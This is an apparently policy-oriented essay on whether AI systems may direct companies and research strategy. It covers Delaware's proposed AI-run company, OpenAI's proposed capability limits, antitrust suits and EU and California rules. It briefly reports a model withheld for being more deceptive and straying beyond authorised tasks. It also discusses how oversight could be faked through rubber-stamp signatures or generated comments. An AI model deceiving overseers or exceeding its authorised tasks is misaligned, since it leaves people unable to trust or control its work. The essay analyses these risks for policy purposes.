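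American states are moving in opposite directions on whether AI can run a company. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* reports that Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have banned legal personhood for AI, and that an Ohio bill would bar AI from serving as a company officer or director. Delaware is considering a new kind of company that an AI agent would manage. Spotlight Delaware (2026) expects that state's legislators to receive the bill in 2027.

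*Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) explains that an AIC is a company that could own property, make contracts and go to court at an AI's direction. A single owner would have to give it enough capital. A state committee would admit companies to a 30-month trial, and officials could suspend any of them. The draft bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), also requires the owner to be able to shut the AI down and to open its records to state auditors. People would still monitor the company, but the law would no longer require them to make its everyday decisions.

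### Did anything in 2026 change who sets strategy?

AI companies and the US government took several steps in 2026 that affect how fast AI develops. None of them requires people to set a company's strategy.

On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree to limit how far AI may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. But a company could stay below every limit and still let AI choose its research direction.

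The proposal could indirectly weaken the pressure to hand over strategy. If every company has to stop at the same limit until it can show that its safeguards are good enough, reaching the limit a month early is worth less, just as speed is worth less in a batch auction. A company could use the wait to let people catch up with the AI's work. But the first company to meet the safety requirements would move on before the others, so some reward for speed would remain.

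This also depends on measuring capability well. OpenAI suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to collaborate. Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. That would be unfortunate, because Christiano thought companies might accidentally train AI to plan further ahead by rewarding it for results.

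OpenAI had already delayed a model voluntarily. Reuters reported in September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short in alignment tests. The model was reportedly more deceptive and worse at keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The episode shows that a leading company will sometimes accept a delay without a law, but the delay concerned which model customers could use, not who decided what research OpenAI did.

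Agreements between companies face a legal obstacle in the United States. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support for slower development from the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said safety work did not have to wait for one.

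The lawsuit is about pace, but it could also discourage companies from promising each other that people will keep deciding strategy. Such a promise might slow them all down, and a customer could complain about that too. A law requiring the same thing would avoid the problem, because the companies wouldn't have to agree among themselves.

The government's own action mostly affects model releases. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system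 in practice.

A wait of up to 30 days before release comes at the end of the project, like the five-day wait in the first example, so it doesn't remove the advantage of having AI direct the research. A company that could keep using the model internally during the wait would lose some sales but no research time.

### Rivals in other countries

A penalty works in the two-company game because it applies to both companies. Suppose e is 1, and one country imposes a penalty of 1.5 while the other imposes none. The first country's company keeps people in charge and earns 1, while the foreign company hands over and earns 4. Without the penalty, both would have handed over and earned 2 each. The penalty protects the country from its own company's mistakes, but it also helps a rival that takes the risk anyway.

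Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez make a similar argument for Delaware's proposal. They say a ban would send AI-run businesses offshore, beyond the reach of any court, so it is better to supervise them at home. Both have a stake in the proposal, since Nay runs the company leading the project with the state and Patibanda-Sanchez is the official who would chair the committee. Spotlight Delaware reports that company taxes and fees already bring the state more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and that Patibanda-Sanchez expects fees from a new type of company to add to this. Competition to attract companies gives states their own reason to relax the rules.

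Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced in *First in the Region* (2025) that an AI called SKAI had joined its board with voting rights, which Delaware's law on directors does not allow. SKAI analyses board decisions since 2008 and other documents. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists it as one of eight members, so the people can easily outvote it. A draft listing document published by HKEX, Hong Kong's stock exchange operator, describes the appointment as a pilot. SKAI is very far from controlling the fund, but a national ban on AI directors wouldn't stop other countries from appointing them.

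Large markets can extend their rules abroad. The EU's AI Act applies to foreign companies that sell AI in the EU, so they can't escape it by moving their headquarters. That gives the EU some power over foreign products, but much less over what foreign laboratories choose to research. The European Commission also says the Act exempts systems built only for military, defence or national security purposes, where rivals may be most afraid of falling behind.

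### AI that never leaves the laboratory

OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, and a company could use an AI to set its research direction without ever releasing it. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, finds that it is still an open question whether the Act covers AI that a developer uses only within its own organisation.

The Act arguably covers AI that a company uses internally, because it applies to developers who put an AI system "into service", which includes supplying it for their own use in the EU. But it exempts AI that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo thinks the most plausible reading covers internal systems in general but excludes those built only for research. On that reading, the Act could cover an AI used in a laboratory's human resources department but not one that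 chooses the laboratory's next experiment.

California's Senate Bill 53 more clearly requires large developers to assess and manage the risk of catastrophe from using their own most advanced models internally. This could lead a company to keep people in charge of research decisions if it judged that handing them to AI was too dangerous. But the law doesn't specify who must make those decisions.

### Showing that a person decided

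Even if a law required people to make strategic decisions, and inspectors could see a laboratory's records, the inspectors would still have to tell whether a person had made each decision or only signed it. If a director signs each of the ten joins in the training-cost project without reading anything, and each signature takes five minutes, the signing takes 50 minutes in total. The laboratory would appear to comply while keeping nearly all of its 2.5-day advantage.

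Inspectors could check how often the director overrules the AI, but strategic decisions are too rare for this to reveal much about how carefully the director reviews them. Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time, and a careful director overrules it only when it is wrong, and always then. With 12 decisions a year, there is a 54% chance that the director never overrules it in a given year, which leaves the same record as a director who approved everything.

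The draft Delaware bill would at least give inspectors more to examine, because its definition of records covers everything the AI agent receives and produces. They could look for signs that the director had asked for other options or changed the aims. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, is doubtful about this kind of monitoring because AI agents can act at enormous speed and scale and make decisions that people can't interpret. A company could also generate questions and comments to make it look as if a director who only signed had made the decision.

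Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, suggests measuring how many actions an AI takes in a row without human involvement. An AI can log its own actions, whereas nobody can fully observe their effects on the world. If experience shows that sequences of up to T − 1 actions carry very little risk, regulators could allow T. This rule might limit long stretches of unsupervised work, but a person could satisfy it by pressing a button after every T actions. A single action can also be strategic, such as assigning all the laboratory's computers to a new project.

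EU data protection law already tries to rule out token approval. World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* explains that where the law restricts fully automated decisions about individuals, a human reviewer counts only if they have the authority to overrule the system and know enough to weigh the relevant data. A similar test for strategy would require more than a signature. Hayes Solicitors' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on High-Risk AI* describes another safeguard in draft guidance on the AI Act, under which a system that ranks job applicants stays high-risk even if a manager approves the final choice. This stops a company from using a nominal reviewer to escape the rules, but it doesn't ensure that the reviewer pays attention.

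Even a conscientious reviewer may lose the ability to judge an AI's work. The *oversight paradox* is that people learn to oversee work by doing it, and AI is now doing the work. A lawyer who has spent two years only reviewing AI-drafted contracts may stop noticing what a contract leaves out. In flight-simulator studies, professional pilots made errors about 55% of the time when an automated system failed, even though they had the information to catch the problem. A director who hasn't worked out a research plan unaided for several years could similarly fail to catch problems in an AI's plan.

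The World Economic Forum article recommends regular practice without AI, just as pilots must sometimes fly without the autopilot. A law could also require directors to write down their own choice before seeing the AI's. That would keep them in practice and give inspectors better evidence. But it would take time, so it would work best during a pause that applied to every competitor.

Sometimes practice won't be enough, because the machine is better at the task. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 fighter pilots, who must keep their hands off the control stick when a catapult launches them from an aircraft carrier, because correcting the computer makes a crash more likely. A law that forced pilots to intervene would lead to deaths. This is a good reason to legally require human decisions about goals and acceptable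 risks, where better prediction isn't enough to determine the right choice, and to leave more of the technical decisions to AI.

### Liability without a new law

Some industries may already have enough reason to keep people involved. Lee's point that banks and healthcare companies accept slower work to avoid serious mistakes also applies to aviation and car manufacturing. The managers who approve decisions also have their own careers to protect, and Understanding AI points out that they won't lose their jobs for holding too many meetings.

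In the two-company game, this raises e + t without a new law about AI. It also avoids some of the problems with inspections, since a court must establish who caused the harm, not whether a director really read the plan. Lee's argument is convincing for a hospital or an airline, where victims can usually identify the company responsible.

Liability is a weaker deterrent in AI research, where the harm from a bad strategy takes longer to appear and is harder to trace. The managers who chose the strategy may have left before anything goes wrong. If the harm costs more than the company's total assets, the company can't pay for all of it.

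Delaware's proposal would make that last problem worse unless the committee sets high capital requirements. Suppose an AI-run company has $5 million and a 10% chance of causing $100 million of damage. The law would normally protect the owner from the company's debts, except in cases such as fraud or failure to provide enough capital, so the owner would expect to lose only $500,000. The owner would therefore expect to lose money by spending $1 million on human review that prevented the accident, even though the review would avoid $10 million of expected damage.
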